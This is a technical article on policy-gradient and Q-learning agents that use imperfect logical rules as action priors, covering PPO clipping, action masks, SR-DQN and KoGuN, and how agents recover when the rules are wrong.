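# Imperfect logical rules as action priors in policy-gradient reinforcement learning, and how agents recover when the rules are wrong

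## Policy gradients, logical rules, and the ways a rule can be wrong

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns a task by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment and chooses an action, and the environment returns a new state and a numerical reward. Because no one shows the agent the right action, the method is general but slow. An agent may need millions of steps to learn something a person could say in a sentence, such as "get the key, then open the door". One remedy is to write such sentences as logical rules and let them influence which actions the agent tries. *Sample-efficient Neuro-symbolic Proximal Policy Optimization* (Murari, Veronese and Meli, 2026) presents two systems that do this, H-PPO-Product and H-PPO-SymLoss, both built on the widely used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) algorithm. Their rules are incomplete, and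 rules from other sources may be false. The main questions are then how much harm a faulty rule does and whether the agent can learn to act against it.

### Learning from a reward that comes at the end

The agent's policy, written π(a | s), gives a probability for each action a in each state s. Training aims at a policy with a high return, the sum of the rewards in an episode with later rewards counting for less:

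$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k}$$

Murari and colleagues used a discount factor γ of 0.99 in their experiments. At that setting, a reward 100 steps away keeps about 37% of its value, and a reward 500 steps away keeps less than 1%.

Many tasks give no reward until the end. In DoorKey, a small grid world, the agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal square, and it is rewarded only for reaching the goal. According to the Farama Foundation's documentation, *Door Key*, this sparse reward makes the task hard for classical algorithms.

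A policy-gradient method adjusts the policy directly. It runs the current policy for a while, estimates how much better each action turned out than the policy's average in that state, and shifts probability toward the actions that did better. The estimate is the advantage, written Â. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, give the usual estimator of the gradient as

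$$g \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat{A}_i\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$$

where N is the number of steps in the batch and θ stands for the parameters of the neural network that computes the policy. To get the advantage, the agent also learns a value function V(s), its forecast of the return from state s. The basic quantity is the error in that forecast after one step, δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s), where s′ is the next state. The advantage is a weighted sum of these errors over the steps that follow.

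If no episode in a batch reaches the goal, every reward is zero, the value function settles near zero, and the advantages carry no information about the task. PPO explores only by sampling from its own policy, which typically becomes less random during training, as OpenAI's tutorial *Proximal Policy Optimization* explains. The first success therefore has to come by luck. Rules can help most here, because they can make a successful sequence of actions more likely before the agent has received any reward.

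### The clipped objective

Collecting experience is expensive, so one would like to take several gradient steps on each batch. With the plain estimator this often changes the policy so much that it ruins it. PPO limits the damage by comparing the new policy with the one that collected the data. The ratio ρ = π_θ(a | s) / π_old(a | s) starts at 1 and moves as the parameters change, and PPO maximises

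$$L^{CLIP}(\theta) = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t\hat{A}_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\right)\right]$$

The clip function raises any ratio below 1 − ε to 1 − ε and lowers any ratio above 1 + ε to 1 + ε. ε is often set to 0.2. Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. The average score was 0.82 with ε = 0.2. Without clipping or a penalty, it was −0.39, which is worse than random.

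For example, if the old policy chose an action with probability 0.10 and ε is 0.2, the interval runs from 0.08 to 0.12.

| Advantage | New probability | Ratio | Term in the objective | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.11 | 1.1 | 1.1 | pushes the probability up |
| +1 | 0.15 | 1.5 | 1.2 | zero |
| +1 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 | pushes the probability up |
| −1 | 0.09 | 0.9 | −0.9 | pushes the probability down |
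| −1 | 0.05 | 0.5 | −0.8 | zero |
| −1 | 0.15 | 1.5 | −1.5 | pushes the probability down |

The gradient vanishes once a good action's probability rises above 0.12 or a bad action's falls below 0.08. If the probability has moved the wrong way, the minimum in the formula selects the unclipped term, so the full gradient still applies. For example, if a good action's probability has fallen to 0.05, the update still raises it.

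Liu (2026), in *The Clipping Function in PPO*, points out that clipping only removes the incentive to move the ratio past the boundary. The ratio can still cross it, because one network computes all the probabilities and an update for other states can also change an action's probability in this state.

After each round of updates, the new policy becomes the old one and the ratio starts again from 1. If every round stopped exactly at the boundary, an action with probability 0.01 would need about 25 rounds of consistently positive advantages to reach 0.9, which is a short time in a training run of millions of steps. The agent must also sample the action, and this condition is harder to meet. A rule that steers the agent away from a good action therefore does harm mainly because the agent rarely tries the action and so gets little evidence that the rule is wrong.

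### Rules, grounding and the indicator

The rules in this field are mostly Horn clauses, written a ← f₁, …, fₙ. If all the conditions to the right of the arrow (the body) hold, the statement to the left (the head) follows. Here the head names an action and the body describes features of the state. Three such rules serve for DoorKey. Murari and colleagues took them from Hazra and De Raedt (2023), in *Deep Explainable Relational Reinforcement Learning*:

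```
pickup(X) ← key(X), sameColor(X,Y), door(Y), notCarrying
toggle(X) ← door(X), locked(X), carryingKey(Z), sameColor(X,Z)
goto(X)   ← goal(X), unlocked
```

Under these rules, the agent should pick up a key that matches the door if its hands are empty, open a locked door if it carries the matching key, and go to the goal once the door is unlocked. The capital letters are variables that stand for objects. A statement that names particular objects, such as key(k1), is a ground atom.

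In DoorKey, the agent observes a 7 × 7 patch of cells, each encoded by object type, colour and state, rather than ground atoms. The rules therefore need a grounding, which translates this patch into statements like sameColor(k1, d1) and matches the symbol "pickup" with the corresponding action of the environment. The grounding consists of one map for states, G_F, and one for actions, G_A. The task designer normally supplies both. *Sample-Efficient Neurosymbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Veronese, Farinelli and Meli, 2026), which applies similar rules to another family of learning algorithms, explicitly assumes that the maps are known in advance, but does not require the vocabulary to cover everything relevant to the task.

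With the grounding in place, the whole rule set (the symbolic policy, π_sym) reduces to a function that returns 0 or 1:

$$I(s,a) = 1 \iff \pi_{sym}(G_F(s)) \models G_A(a)$$

The symbol ⊨ means "entails". In a state with a yellow key k1, a locked yellow door d1 and an agent with empty hands, substituting k1 for X and d1 for Y satisfies the body of the pickup rule. The toggle rule fails because the agent carries nothing, and the goto rule fails because the door is locked. So the indicator is 1 for "pick up" and 0 for turning left, turning right, moving forward and toggling. An action with a 0 is still allowed. The 0 can mean either that the rules entail some other action or that no rule applies in this state.

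### Three test environments

Murari and colleagues ran DoorKey on grids of 8 × 8 and 16 × 16 cells with one, two or four keys. The agent needs the key that matches the door. It earns 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / steps allowed) if it succeeds and 0 if it never finishes, with 640 steps allowed on the small grid and 2,560 on the large one. For example, finishing the small grid in 64 steps earns 0.91.

OfficeWorld is a 9 × 12 grid laid out as a floor plan, with a coffee machine, a mail point, an office, rooms labelled A to D and decorative plants. The agent moves up, down, left or right. Typical tasks are to bring coffee and mail to the office or to visit rooms A, B and C in order. In the version that Veronese and colleagues describe, stepping on a plant ends the episode in failure. The environment comes from research on reward machines, which are automata that track progress through a task and give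 rewards along the way.

The WaterWorld tasks come from the same line of research. WaterWorld is a two-dimensional box in which coloured balls move at constant speed and bounce off the walls. The agent steers a white ball by changing its velocity and must touch other balls in a set order of colours, such as red and then green. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines ten of these tasks. In some of them, the agent fails if it touches a ball of the wrong colour.

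### Where the rules come from

The simplest source of rules is a person who knows the task. *Heterogeneous Knowledge for Augmented Modular Reinforcement Learning* (2023) lists six hand-written rules for grid worlds in the DoorKey family. One rule is to pick up a visible key if it is within reach and otherwise move toward it. Another is not to walk forward into lava.

Rules can also come from an agent's own experience on tasks small enough to solve without help. One records which actions led to success in which states, then searches for short clauses that reproduce those choices. Murari and colleagues say they induced their rules this way on the easiest instances (for DoorKey, the 8 × 8 grid with one key) and transferred them unchanged to the harder ones. However, their appendix credits the DoorKey rules to earlier work by Hazra and De Raedt, who instead obtained them by using a policy gradient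 to train a network that proposes which conditions belong in the body of each rule.

Their results show why transferring rules can be useful. On the training task, the learned rules averaged a reward of 0.80, below the 0.90 of an ordinary neural network. When the researchers added more doors and keys, the rules' average reward was 0.78, while the network's fell to 0.20.

A third method mines rules from a trained policy. *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues, 2025) does this with a system called LEGIBLE, which records 600 episodes of a trained agent and runs a standard rule-learning algorithm on them. The resulting rules describe actions that the agent either takes or avoids in particular situations. LEGIBLE discards every rule that agrees with the recorded behaviour less than 90% of the time or applies in fewer than 1%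 of cases. It then generalises the rest using symmetries that a human specifies. For example, it mines the rule "do not go north if there is a wall to the north" from a Pac-Man agent and derives the same rule for east, south and west.

The 90% measures agreement with the trained agent, so a rule that describes the agent's consistent bad habit still counts as accurate. Tappler and colleagues guard against this by testing each generalised set of rules in the game. In the Pac-Man levels, only 8% to 16% of the sets raised the score significantly, so even rules that faithfully describe a competent agent mostly bring no measurable gain when generalised and enforced. A combination of sets that passed the test raised the average score on the smallest level from about 1,024 to 1,269, while twice as much ordinary training left it at 1,018.

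### How a rule can be wrong

The most common defect is a gap, where no rule covers the agent's situation. Suppose the agent has picked up a blue key and the door is yellow. The pickup rule does not apply because the agent's hands are full, the toggle rule does not apply because the key does not match, and the goto rule does not apply because the door is still locked. The indicator is therefore 0 for every action in a state where the agent needs guidance. Induction on small tasks tends to produce such gaps, because a grid with a single key contains no example of holding the wrong key. The rules for OfficeWorld and WaterWorld leave out whole sub-tasks. A gap does no direct harm, since the agent falls back on ordinary learning in those states.

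A rule can also suggest an action too early. Veronese and colleagues note that the pickup action in DoorKey has an effect only when the agent stands in front of a key, but the body of the pickup rule has no distance condition. If the grounding makes key(X) true as soon as a key comes into view, the rule entails "pick up" from several cells away, where the action does nothing. Hazra and De Raedt learned the rule in a version of the task where a single high-level action covered both walking to the key and taking it, so the rule was correct there. It became premature when it was moved to an environment where these are separate actions. Each useless attempt on the 8 × 8 grid lowers the final reward by only 0.0014, but the agent gets no closer to the key while it keeps trying to pick it up.

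Rules may impose an order that the task does not need. In a Minecraft-like grid world that Toro Icarte and colleagues used, making a bridge requires collecting iron and wood, in either order, and visiting the factory. An older way of specifying the task used a fixed sequence of sub-goals, which forced a choice between the two orders. An agent instructed to get iron first would walk past nearby wood and return for it later, so it would still build the bridge but take a longer path. A rule that reversed a necessary order, such as opening a door before getting its key, would be worse because no path satisfies it.

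Some rules recommend the wrong action. The hand-written rule to pick up any key in view is correct in a grid with one key. In a grid with four keys, only one of which fits, it sends the agent to whichever key is in view because the rule has no condition on the key's colour.

In other cases the rule is correct but its grounding is wrong. In *Using Advice in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues gave an agent advice such as "get the key", together with an estimate of how many moves would remain after each action. The estimate counts rows and columns but ignores walls, an error that inspecting the rule would not reveal. If the agent is three cells to the left of the key, the estimate for "move right" is two remaining moves, even when a wall is in between.

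Lastly, an instruction may be too abstract to match any single move. "Go to the office" is good advice, but OfficeWorld has only up, down, left and right, and which of them leads toward the office depends on where the agent stands. The third DoorKey rule is similar. Murari and colleagues treat it as a high-level navigation directive, but their formal framework requires every symbolic action to correspond to at least one real action. If the designer matches "goto" with all the movement actions, the indicator is 1 for each of them, so the rule doesn't favor any direction. If the designer matches it with "forward" alone, the rule is wrong whenever the agent faces away from the goal. To provide usable guidance, the grounding must compute the route, which already solves part of the task.

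### Advice, constraints and recovery

How much any of these errors matters depends on whether the rule acts as a constraint or as advice. A constraint removes actions from the agent's choice, while advice makes some actions more likely or more attractive and leaves the others available. LEGIBLE imposes constraints. If positive rules favour exactly one action, the system executes it, and otherwise it blocks every action that a negative rule names. If the premature pickup rule were a constraint, the agent would stay in place, reaching for a key several cells away until the episode ended, and training could not help. If the rule were advice, the agent would waste some steps but could still learn to walk to the key first.

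Toro Icarte and colleagues drew this distinction in their work on advice. Their agent builds a model of its environment and uses the advice only to decide which unexplored transitions to try first. Because it eventually tries all the reachable ones, it is guaranteed to converge to an optimal policy in a deterministic environment, however bad the advice. PPO has no such guarantee. It learns only from the actions it samples, and according to the OpenAI tutorial, it can get trapped in local optima as its policy grows less random. Experiments are therefore needed to establish whether a PPO agent recovers from a bad rule.

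An agent can recover from faulty rules in two senses. It recovers in final return if it ends up with at least the return that the same algorithm reaches without rules. It recovers in time if the rules delay its learning only slightly compared with the length of the unguided run. The delay is the number of interactions the guided agent needs to reach a fixed level of return, minus the number the unguided agent needs. It is negative when the rules help and may be positive when they are faulty.

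Even good advice can speed up early learning but delay finding the best policy. In one experiment, Toro Icarte and colleagues placed the agent in a room of 25 × 50 cells with a key, a locked door and nails on the floor. Agents advised to get the key, or to get the key and then go to the door, soon found a policy that did so, and they reached a modest return sooner than the unadvised agent. However, they took longer to find the best policy because they had put off exploring the area nearby. Advice to visit a place far from any optimal path gave comparable results.

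Recovery in final return also depends on what the unguided agent can do. On a set of larger random maps in the same study, the agent without advice never reached the last door in 50,000 training steps, so a guided agent could match it without reaching the door either. The comparison is therefore a useful test of recovery only on tasks that the unguided algorithm can solve. On harder tasks, a guided agent's success shows that its rules were useful, but its failure does not show that the rules were to blame.

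## Rules in Q-learning agents: from hard bans to SR-DQN

The two H-PPO systems grew out of work on Q-learning, a family of algorithms that learn the value of each action instead of adjusting a policy directly. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the return the agent expects if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as it can afterwards. After each step, the agent moves its estimate toward the reward it received plus the discounted value of the best next action:

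$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

where α is the step size. To choose an action, an ε-greedy agent picks at random with probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest Q-value. ε usually starts near 1 and falls as training goes on. A deep Q-network (DQN) computes the Q-values with a neural network, stores past transitions in a memory and trains on random samples from it.

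Rules are easy to add to Q-learning because the update is the same whether the agent, a random draw or a rule chose the action. If the agent keeps its values in a table, they converge to the correct ones as long as it keeps trying every action in every state. A neural network has no such guarantee, but a good first test of any scheme for adding rules is still whether every action keeps some chance of being tried.

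### Rules that overrule the agent

An early scheme passed or failed this test depending on its decay rate. *Faster and Safer Training by Embedding High-Level Knowledge into Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2019) compares the action a DQN proposes with the rules. If the rules suggest other actions, the system switches to one of those with probability p₀dᵗ, where t is the time step and d is the decay rate. For "acceleration rules", p₀ is 1 and d is 0.8, so the chance of an override is 11% at step 10 and 1% at step 20. For "safety rules", d is 1, so the chance of an override never decays.

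The influence of a false acceleration rule therefore fades, but a false safety rule constrains the agent permanently. The text describes the decay as happening over the course of training, but the pseudocode restarts t in every episode. As written, this would let acceleration rules dominate the opening steps of every episode, however long the agent had trained. Zhang and colleagues tested only helpful rules, such as moving the paddle toward the ball in Breakout. These cut the time needed to reach a fixed reward by 32% in Breakout, 20% in Flappy Bird and 8% in a shooting game.

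*Don't do it* (Nikonova, Xue and Renz, 2022) adds rules to ε-greedy action selection that forbid moves such as stepping up when a car is directly above. One variant, Guided Exploration, applies the rules only to random actions. A second, Full Guidance, also replaces a forbidden greedy action with a random safe one. Both beat plain DQN in all five games tested. In Ms. Pac-Man, the best score rose from 2,780 with DQN to 3,558 with Guided Exploration and 3,820 with Full Guidance.

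These were favourable conditions, since the researchers had picked games in which staying safe helps the score. They concede that the best performance could in theory require an unsafe action, and say that they put safety first. Under Guided Exploration, the agent can recover from a bad rule only if the network happens to give a forbidden action the highest Q-value, in which case the agent will try the action and learn its value. Full Guidance prevents this, except in states where every action breaks a rule.

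### Why a wrong mask leaves nothing to learn from

A hard mask is the strictest kind of ban. Policy networks usually implement it by replacing the raw score of each forbidden action with minus infinity before converting the scores to probabilities. If three actions have equal scores and the third is masked, their probabilities change from ⅓ each to ½, ½ and 0.

Because the mask forbids the third action, the agent never samples it and never gets an estimate of its advantage. In an ordinary policy, when one action does worse than expected, its probability falls and the probabilities of all the others rise, including those the agent has hardly tried. A mask prevents this by keeping the forbidden action's probability at zero, however badly the permitted actions do. A masked Q-learning agent has the same problem, because its replay memory contains no transitions with the forbidden action and the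 network therefore has no training target for it.

Suppose a DoorKey grounding misreads the door's colour, and a mask therefore forbids opening the door with the key that fits. Every path to the goal includes that action, so every episode ends with zero reward, and further training cannot show the agent that the rule is wrong. If the agent could still take the action once in every hundred visits to the door, a single successful episode could show the mistake.

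When the forbidden action is useful but not essential, the loss is smaller and easier to measure. Stappert, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research*, trained PPO agents to reorder stock. A standard heuristic is to order enough to bring the total of stock and outstanding orders up to a fixed level. One mask allowed only orders close to the heuristic's amount, and another allowed only orders at least that large.

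The heuristic approaches the optimum when running out of stock is very expensive. When a lost sale cost only as much as holding one item, the agent without a mask did best after a million training steps. With random delivery times, its average cost was 3.27, against 3.56 and 3.79 for the two masked agents. When a lost sale cost four times as much, the unmasked agent did worst, with an average cost of 8.31 against 7.93 and 8.11. Whether the mask helped therefore depended on the cost of a lost sale, and the masked agents had no way to learn whether it was helping.

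Designers accept this risk because a good mask can help an agent learn a task it could not learn otherwise. In another experiment by Stappert and colleagues, the agent could switch off air conditioning three times a day to keep electricity use below a limit, but found out only at the end of the day whether it had succeeded. Without a mask, it never learned to stay below the limit. When a mask allowed switching off only at times of high predicted demand, the agent succeeded in all 100 test runs with perfect forecasts and in 61 with moderately noisy ones.

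### Masks that learn their grounding

The newest hard masks learn to recognise when a rule applies. Han, Dastani and Wang (2026), in *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested such a system, NSAM, on puzzles such as Sudoku and placing queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. The designer supplies a precondition for each action, for example that a digit must not already appear in the row or column, but does not specify how to read the digits from the raw input, which may be an image.

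NSAM works this out in several steps:

1. Before training, it compiles the logical constraints into a circuit that gives zero probability to any impossible description of the board, such as two digits in one cell.
2. A neural network reads the current state and sets the circuit's remaining probabilities.
3. The circuit returns the most probable description, and NSAM checks each action's precondition against it.
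4. Actions that fail the check get probability zero, the others are rescaled to sum to one, and PPO trains the resulting policy.

On the 5 × 5 Sudoku, NSAM reached a reward of 2.7 and broke a constraint in 4.3% of training episodes. Plain PPO scored −5.2 and broke a constraint in every episode. A method with soft masks, which make forbidden actions less likely but still possible, scored −3.3 with violations in 18.3% of episodes. When the rules are certainly true, as they are in Sudoku, leaving forbidden actions possible only lowers performance.

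The grounding can still be wrong, and wrongly allowed actions are easier to correct than wrongly blocked ones. NSAM trains its grounding on actions the agent has carried out, each labelled by whether it broke a constraint. If the mask lets a bad action through, the agent tries it, gets a negative label and corrects the grounding. The agent can't try a good action that the mask blocks, so it gets no label for that action and correction depends on other actions that involve the same facts. This can work. In one test, Han and colleagues trained NSAM on a single bad move, and the probability of four related actions fell. But NSAM can't correct a false precondition in a similar way, because the designer fixes the preconditions in advance. Han and colleagues leave incorrect constraints to future work.

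Two other lines of research change the mask itself. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall et al., 2025) starts from a shield, a program that blocks actions that would violate a formal specification. In the paper's example, a mine pump must run when the water is high and stop when there is methane, and the specification assumes that the two never coincide. If they do, a fixed shield has no defined behaviour. The adaptive shield detects the broken assumption, uses a rule-learning program to weaken the specification and builds a new shield. However, it adapts only when events contradict its assumptions, so a ban that merely keeps the agent from a better reward would stay in place.

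In *Confessions of a Masked MDP* (Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy, 2026), the agent starts with no mask and learns one, treating every action as allowed until the evidence rules it out. Each attempt reveals an exact score that shows whether the action is valid, and an invalid attempt ends the useful part of the episode. If d numbers describe each state and action, and validity depends on them linearly, the agent makes at most d invalid attempts. Learning from failed episodes is acceptable in a simulator but may not be where a mistake does real damage.

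### SR-DQN: weighting the random choices

SR-DQN (SR stands for symbolic reasoning) uses rules to influence both the agent's random choices and its greedy ones, without banning any actions. Veronese and colleagues presented it in the paper on sample-efficient neurosymbolic learning. Veronese, Farinelli and Meli then published a revised version at the KR 2026 conference, titled *Symbolic Knowledge Transfer for Sample-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Both versions use the same equations and settings.

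In the random choices, a parameter ρ expresses confidence in the rules. Each suggested action gets the weight ρ and every other action gets 1 − ρ, and the agent divides the weights by their sum to obtain probabilities. With n actions, of which k are suggested, the probability of each suggested action is

$$P(\text{suggested}) = \frac{\rho}{k\rho + (n-k)(1-\rho)}$$

With DoorKey's five actions, one suggestion and the chosen confidence ρ of 0.8, the weights are 0.8 and four times 0.2, which add up to 1.6. The suggested action therefore gets probability 0.5 instead of the usual 0.2, and the others get 0.125 each. For the agent to follow the rule 80% of the time, ρ would have to be about 0.94. At ρ = 0.5 all the weights are equal, so the suggestion has no effect. If no rule applies, the agent chooses uniformly.

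A small bias compounds into a large effect over a sequence of steps, and at this setting good advice helps far more than bad advice hurts. If the agent needs ten particular random actions in a row, correct suggestions at every step make the sequence 2.5¹⁰, or about 9,500, times more likely. Wrong suggestions at every step make it about 110 times less likely.

A wrong rule takes longer to overcome as ρ approaches 1. Suppose the rules suggest a wrong action and the agent chooses at random. The average number of visits to the state before it tries the right action is 5 without rules, 8 with ρ = 0.8, 23 with ρ = 0.95 and 103 with ρ = 0.99. At ρ = 1 the agent never tries it, so the advice acts as a mask. Veronese and colleagues allow only values below 1. Murari and colleagues exclude full confidence from H-PPO-SymLoss for the same reason, noting that it would make the search incomplete.

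### SR-DQN: rescaling the greedy choices

When the agent acts greedily, SR-DQN first multiplies each Q-value by

$$k_a = 1 + \varepsilon\, w_a$$

where w_a is the action's weight, ρ or 1 − ρ, and ε is the current exploration rate. The agent then takes the action with the highest product. Suppose the rules wrongly suggest an action worth 0.50 when the right action is worth 0.60. With ρ = 0.8, the agent chooses correctly once

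$$0.50\,(1 + 0.8\varepsilon) < 0.60\,(1 + 0.2\varepsilon)$$

which holds when ε is below about 0.36. Here the weights are used without dividing by their sum. The description of the method leaves this point open, and with normalised weights of 0.5 and 0.125 the threshold would be 0.57.

The following table gives the factors for ρ = 0.8 and the lead in Q-value that the right action needs over a wrong suggestion.

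| ε | Factor for the suggested action | Factor for other actions | Lead needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.80 | 1.20 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 1.40 | 1.10 | 27% |
| 0.3 | 1.24 | 1.06 | 17% |
| 0.05 | 1.04 | 1.01 | 3% |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | none |

In DoorKey, ε falls from 1 to 0.3 over the first 30% of the episodes and stays there. In OfficeWorld, it falls to 0.05 over the first 10%. Neither schedule reaches zero, so some bias toward the rules remains permanently. In DoorKey, a wrong suggestion worth 0.55 would still rank above a right action worth 0.60 at the end of training.

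A 17% lead is hard to reach, because a Q-value is calculated as if the agent makes a mistake once and then acts well. Under the premature pickup rule, for example, each attempt to take a key from a distance wastes one step. With a discount factor of 0.99, the Q-value of the attempt is therefore only about 1% below that of walking toward the key, so the greedy choice is the same useless attempt at every step. Only random choices can get the agent moving, and at ε = 0.3 they select something other than "pick up" in 15% of steps. By the same arithmetic, the right action becomes the greedy choice only if the mistake wastes at least about 16 steps in DoorKey, or about three in OfficeWorld.

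The good DoorKey results suggest that the rule seldom misfired like this in practice. The example still qualifies Veronese and colleagues' claim that the long-term learning dynamics of the underlying algorithm remain unaffected. The claim holds for the Q-value update, which SR-DQN leaves unchanged, but the agent's behaviour stays biased as long as ε is above zero. An agent that acted on its unscaled Q-values after training would not have this bias.

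Multiplication also makes the bias depend on the sign and size of the Q-values. If two actions are both worth −0.50, then at ε = 1 the suggested one becomes −0.90 and the other −0.60, so the rule steers the agent away from the suggested action. In DoorKey and OfficeWorld, rewards are never negative, so the true Q-values are not negative either, although an untrained network may output negative estimates. In a task with a penalty at every step, this reversal could be common. Large positive values make the bias too strong. Adding 10 to both values in the earlier example leaves the right action 0.10 ahead, but the agent now chooses it only once ε falls below 0.016. A fixed bonus for suggested actions would avoid both problems.

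In the KR version of this step, SR-DQN rescales the Q-values only when a rule applies. This change does not affect behaviour, because when no rule applies, every action has the weight 1 − ρ, and multiplying all the Q-values by the same positive factor preserves their order.

### Results in DoorKey and OfficeWorld

Veronese and colleagues compared SR-DQN with plain DQN and with a DQN that received extra rewards from a reward machine, running each method with five random seeds. They tuned the DQN on the easiest tasks and kept its settings for the harder ones, so the baselines were not tuned for the larger maps.

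In DoorKey, the rules came from a 5 × 5 grid with one key and one door. On 8 × 8 maps with one key, all three methods reached optimal performance, so the rules did no lasting damage on a task that plain DQN can solve. With two or four keys, SR-DQN clearly outperformed both baselines. Veronese and colleagues reported in the first version that its average return was more than twice that of DQN, but the KR version does not include this figure. SR-DQN also did best on 16 × 16 maps with one and two keys. With four keys on the large map, every method did so poorly that the researchers left the results out.

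OfficeWorld is a better test of recovery, because some of the transferred rules are wrong for the new task. The coffee rules say to fetch coffee and then go to the office. In the task that also requires mail, an agent with coffee but no mail gets the suggestion to go to the office too early. The rules for visiting rooms A and B cause a similar problem when the task adds room C. In the KR version they read:

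```
goto(A) ← not visited(A), not hittingDecors
goto(B) ← visited(A), not hittingDecors
```

The second rule does not require that B is still unvisited, so it keeps suggesting B after the agent has been there, when the agent should leave for C. This version of the room rules adds conditions about decorations, which stop the rules from sending the agent into a plant. The system turns "go to" into a move by checking whether the target lies to the left, to the right or straight ahead.

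After 250,000 steps, SR-DQN had the highest average return on both tasks and varied less between runs than DQN. The reward-machine agent learned more slowly and ended with a lower return. SR-DQN can therefore tolerate advice that is right for the first part of a task and wrong for the rest. The low final ε probably helps, since it leaves the rules an advantage of only 3%. However, the experiment does not separate the benefit of the good early advice from the harm of the later advice. The researchers also did not test rules that were wrong from the start, so the results do not show how long SR-DQN would take to recover from them.

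Consulting the rules adds little training time. Training on the 8 × 8 map with one key took 1 hour 24 minutes with the rules and 1 hour 20 minutes without them, and the increase across all tasks was between 1.3% and 5%. The rules here are short and refer to few objects. The increase could grow quickly with more complicated rules, because a rule with v variables and N objects has up to Nᵛ versions to check. With ten objects, two variables give up to 100 versions and four give up to 10,000.

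### Which parts of SR-DQN matter

Veronese and colleagues switched off parts of the system on the 8 × 8 map with four keys to find out where the improvement comes from. Rescaling only the greedy choices did almost as well as the full system. Weighting only the random choices improved on DQN by less, but the return rose faster at the very beginning. These results fit the way ε changes during training. At the start ε is 1, so every choice is random and only the weighting has an effect. Later most choices are greedy, and rescaling can affect them only once the Q-values differ from zero.

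Performance was worse when ρ was 0.5 or lower, and also when it was close to 1. The researchers attribute the poor results at low values to rules with too little influence. That is true at exactly 0.5, where the rules have no influence, but below 0.5 they make the suggested actions less likely. At ρ = 0.2, a suggested action has a probability of about 0.06 in a random choice, less than a third of what it would be without the rules. The researchers attribute the poor results near ρ = 1 to too much reliance on rules learned from simpler versions of the task, which is consistent with the steep rise in waiting times there.

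The tests of ε are harder to interpret. Performance dropped significantly when ε fell faster and to a lower final value than in the chosen schedule, and training became unstable when the final value was too high. Veronese and colleagues read the drop as a sign that the rules had too little influence. But ε also sets how often the agent acts at random, so lowering it reduces both exploration and guidance from the rules, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects. For the same reason, a designer cannot phase out a doubtful rule in SR-DQN without also ending the exploration the agent needs to discover that the rule is wrong.

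## KoGuN: fuzzy rules built into the policy network

SR-DQN applies its rules outside the network, so training never corrects the Q-values for the bias that the rules cause. A policy-gradient method can make the rules part of the policy, so every update accounts for their influence. *KoGuN* ("knowledge guided policy network"), by Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2020), is an early system of this kind, built on PPO. (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, whose rules override a DQN, are a separate group.) KoGuN is meant for human rules that are imprecise, cover only some states and perform poorly on their own. To recover from such rules, it adjusts a weight on each rule during training, revises the rules' suggestions with a neural network, and reduces their influence over time on a schedule.

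### From a fuzzy rule to a preference

The rules described so far either apply in a state or do not. A fuzzy rule applies to a degree. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a learner driver who knows to steer left when the car is far to the right of the road's centre, but has no exact idea of what counts as far. A membership function turns the distance x into a number between 0 and 1:

$$\mu_{large}(x) = \mathrm{clip}(0.5x - 1,\ 0,\ 1)$$

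A distance of 2 has membership 0 in "large", a distance of 3 has 0.5, and a distance of 4 or more has 1. The rule "if the distance is large, steer left" therefore gains strength gradually as the car drifts.

A rule with several preconditions is as strong as its weakest one. KoGuN also multiplies each precondition by a trainable weight β, and the whole rule by one more. For rule l with k preconditions, the strength is

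$$\text{strength}_l = \beta_l^{k+1}\,\min\left[\beta_l^1\mu_{l_1}(s_1),\ \dots,\ \beta_l^k\mu_{l_k}(s_k)\right]$$

All the weights start at 1, but a designer can give a more trusted rule a higher starting weight. When several rules recommend the same action, the strongest one sets the preference for that action. Suppose two rules recommend pushing a cart to the left. The preconditions of the first hold to degrees 0.8 and 0.3, and those of the second to degrees 0.2 and 0.3. The rules then have strengths of 0.3 and 0.2, so the preference for pushing left is 0.3.

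PPO trains the rule weights together with the rest of the policy, so it can reduce the influence of a rule that leads to bad outcomes. But adjusting a weight cannot change which action a rule recommends or add a missing condition. For example, lowering the weight of the DoorKey rule that recommends pickup too early would weaken the recommendation equally when the agent is far from the key, where pickup is useless, and when it is in front of the key, where pickup is right. KoGuN needs its second component to distinguish these situations.

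### The refine module

The refine module is a small neural network that takes the rules' preferences p, one number per action, and returns revised preferences p′ between 0 and 1. How it should revise them depends on the state. In the simpler of two designs, the network takes both the state and the preferences as input. In the other, a hypernetwork (a network that outputs another network's weights) uses the state to generate the refine module's weights and biases, and the preferences then pass through the module.

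Both designs can reverse a rule's suggestion in some states and keep it in others. They can also fill gaps in the rules, because the revised preferences depend on the state even when no rule fires and p is zero for every action.

The refine module takes p as input, so ordinary training would send gradients back through it into the rule weights. Zhang and colleagues block this path, reasoning that the module could damage the rules before it has learned anything useful. The rule weights therefore receive gradients only through the rules' direct contribution to the policy.

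The final policy combines the two sets of preferences:

$$\pi(\cdot \mid s) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{w_1\,p + w_2\,p'}{\tau}\right), \qquad w_1 + w_2 = 1$$

The softmax function turns scores into probabilities, and a low temperature τ makes those probabilities differ more. Zhang and colleagues used τ = 0.1. The rules' share w₁ starts at 0.7 and falls linearly to 0.1 by the end of training.

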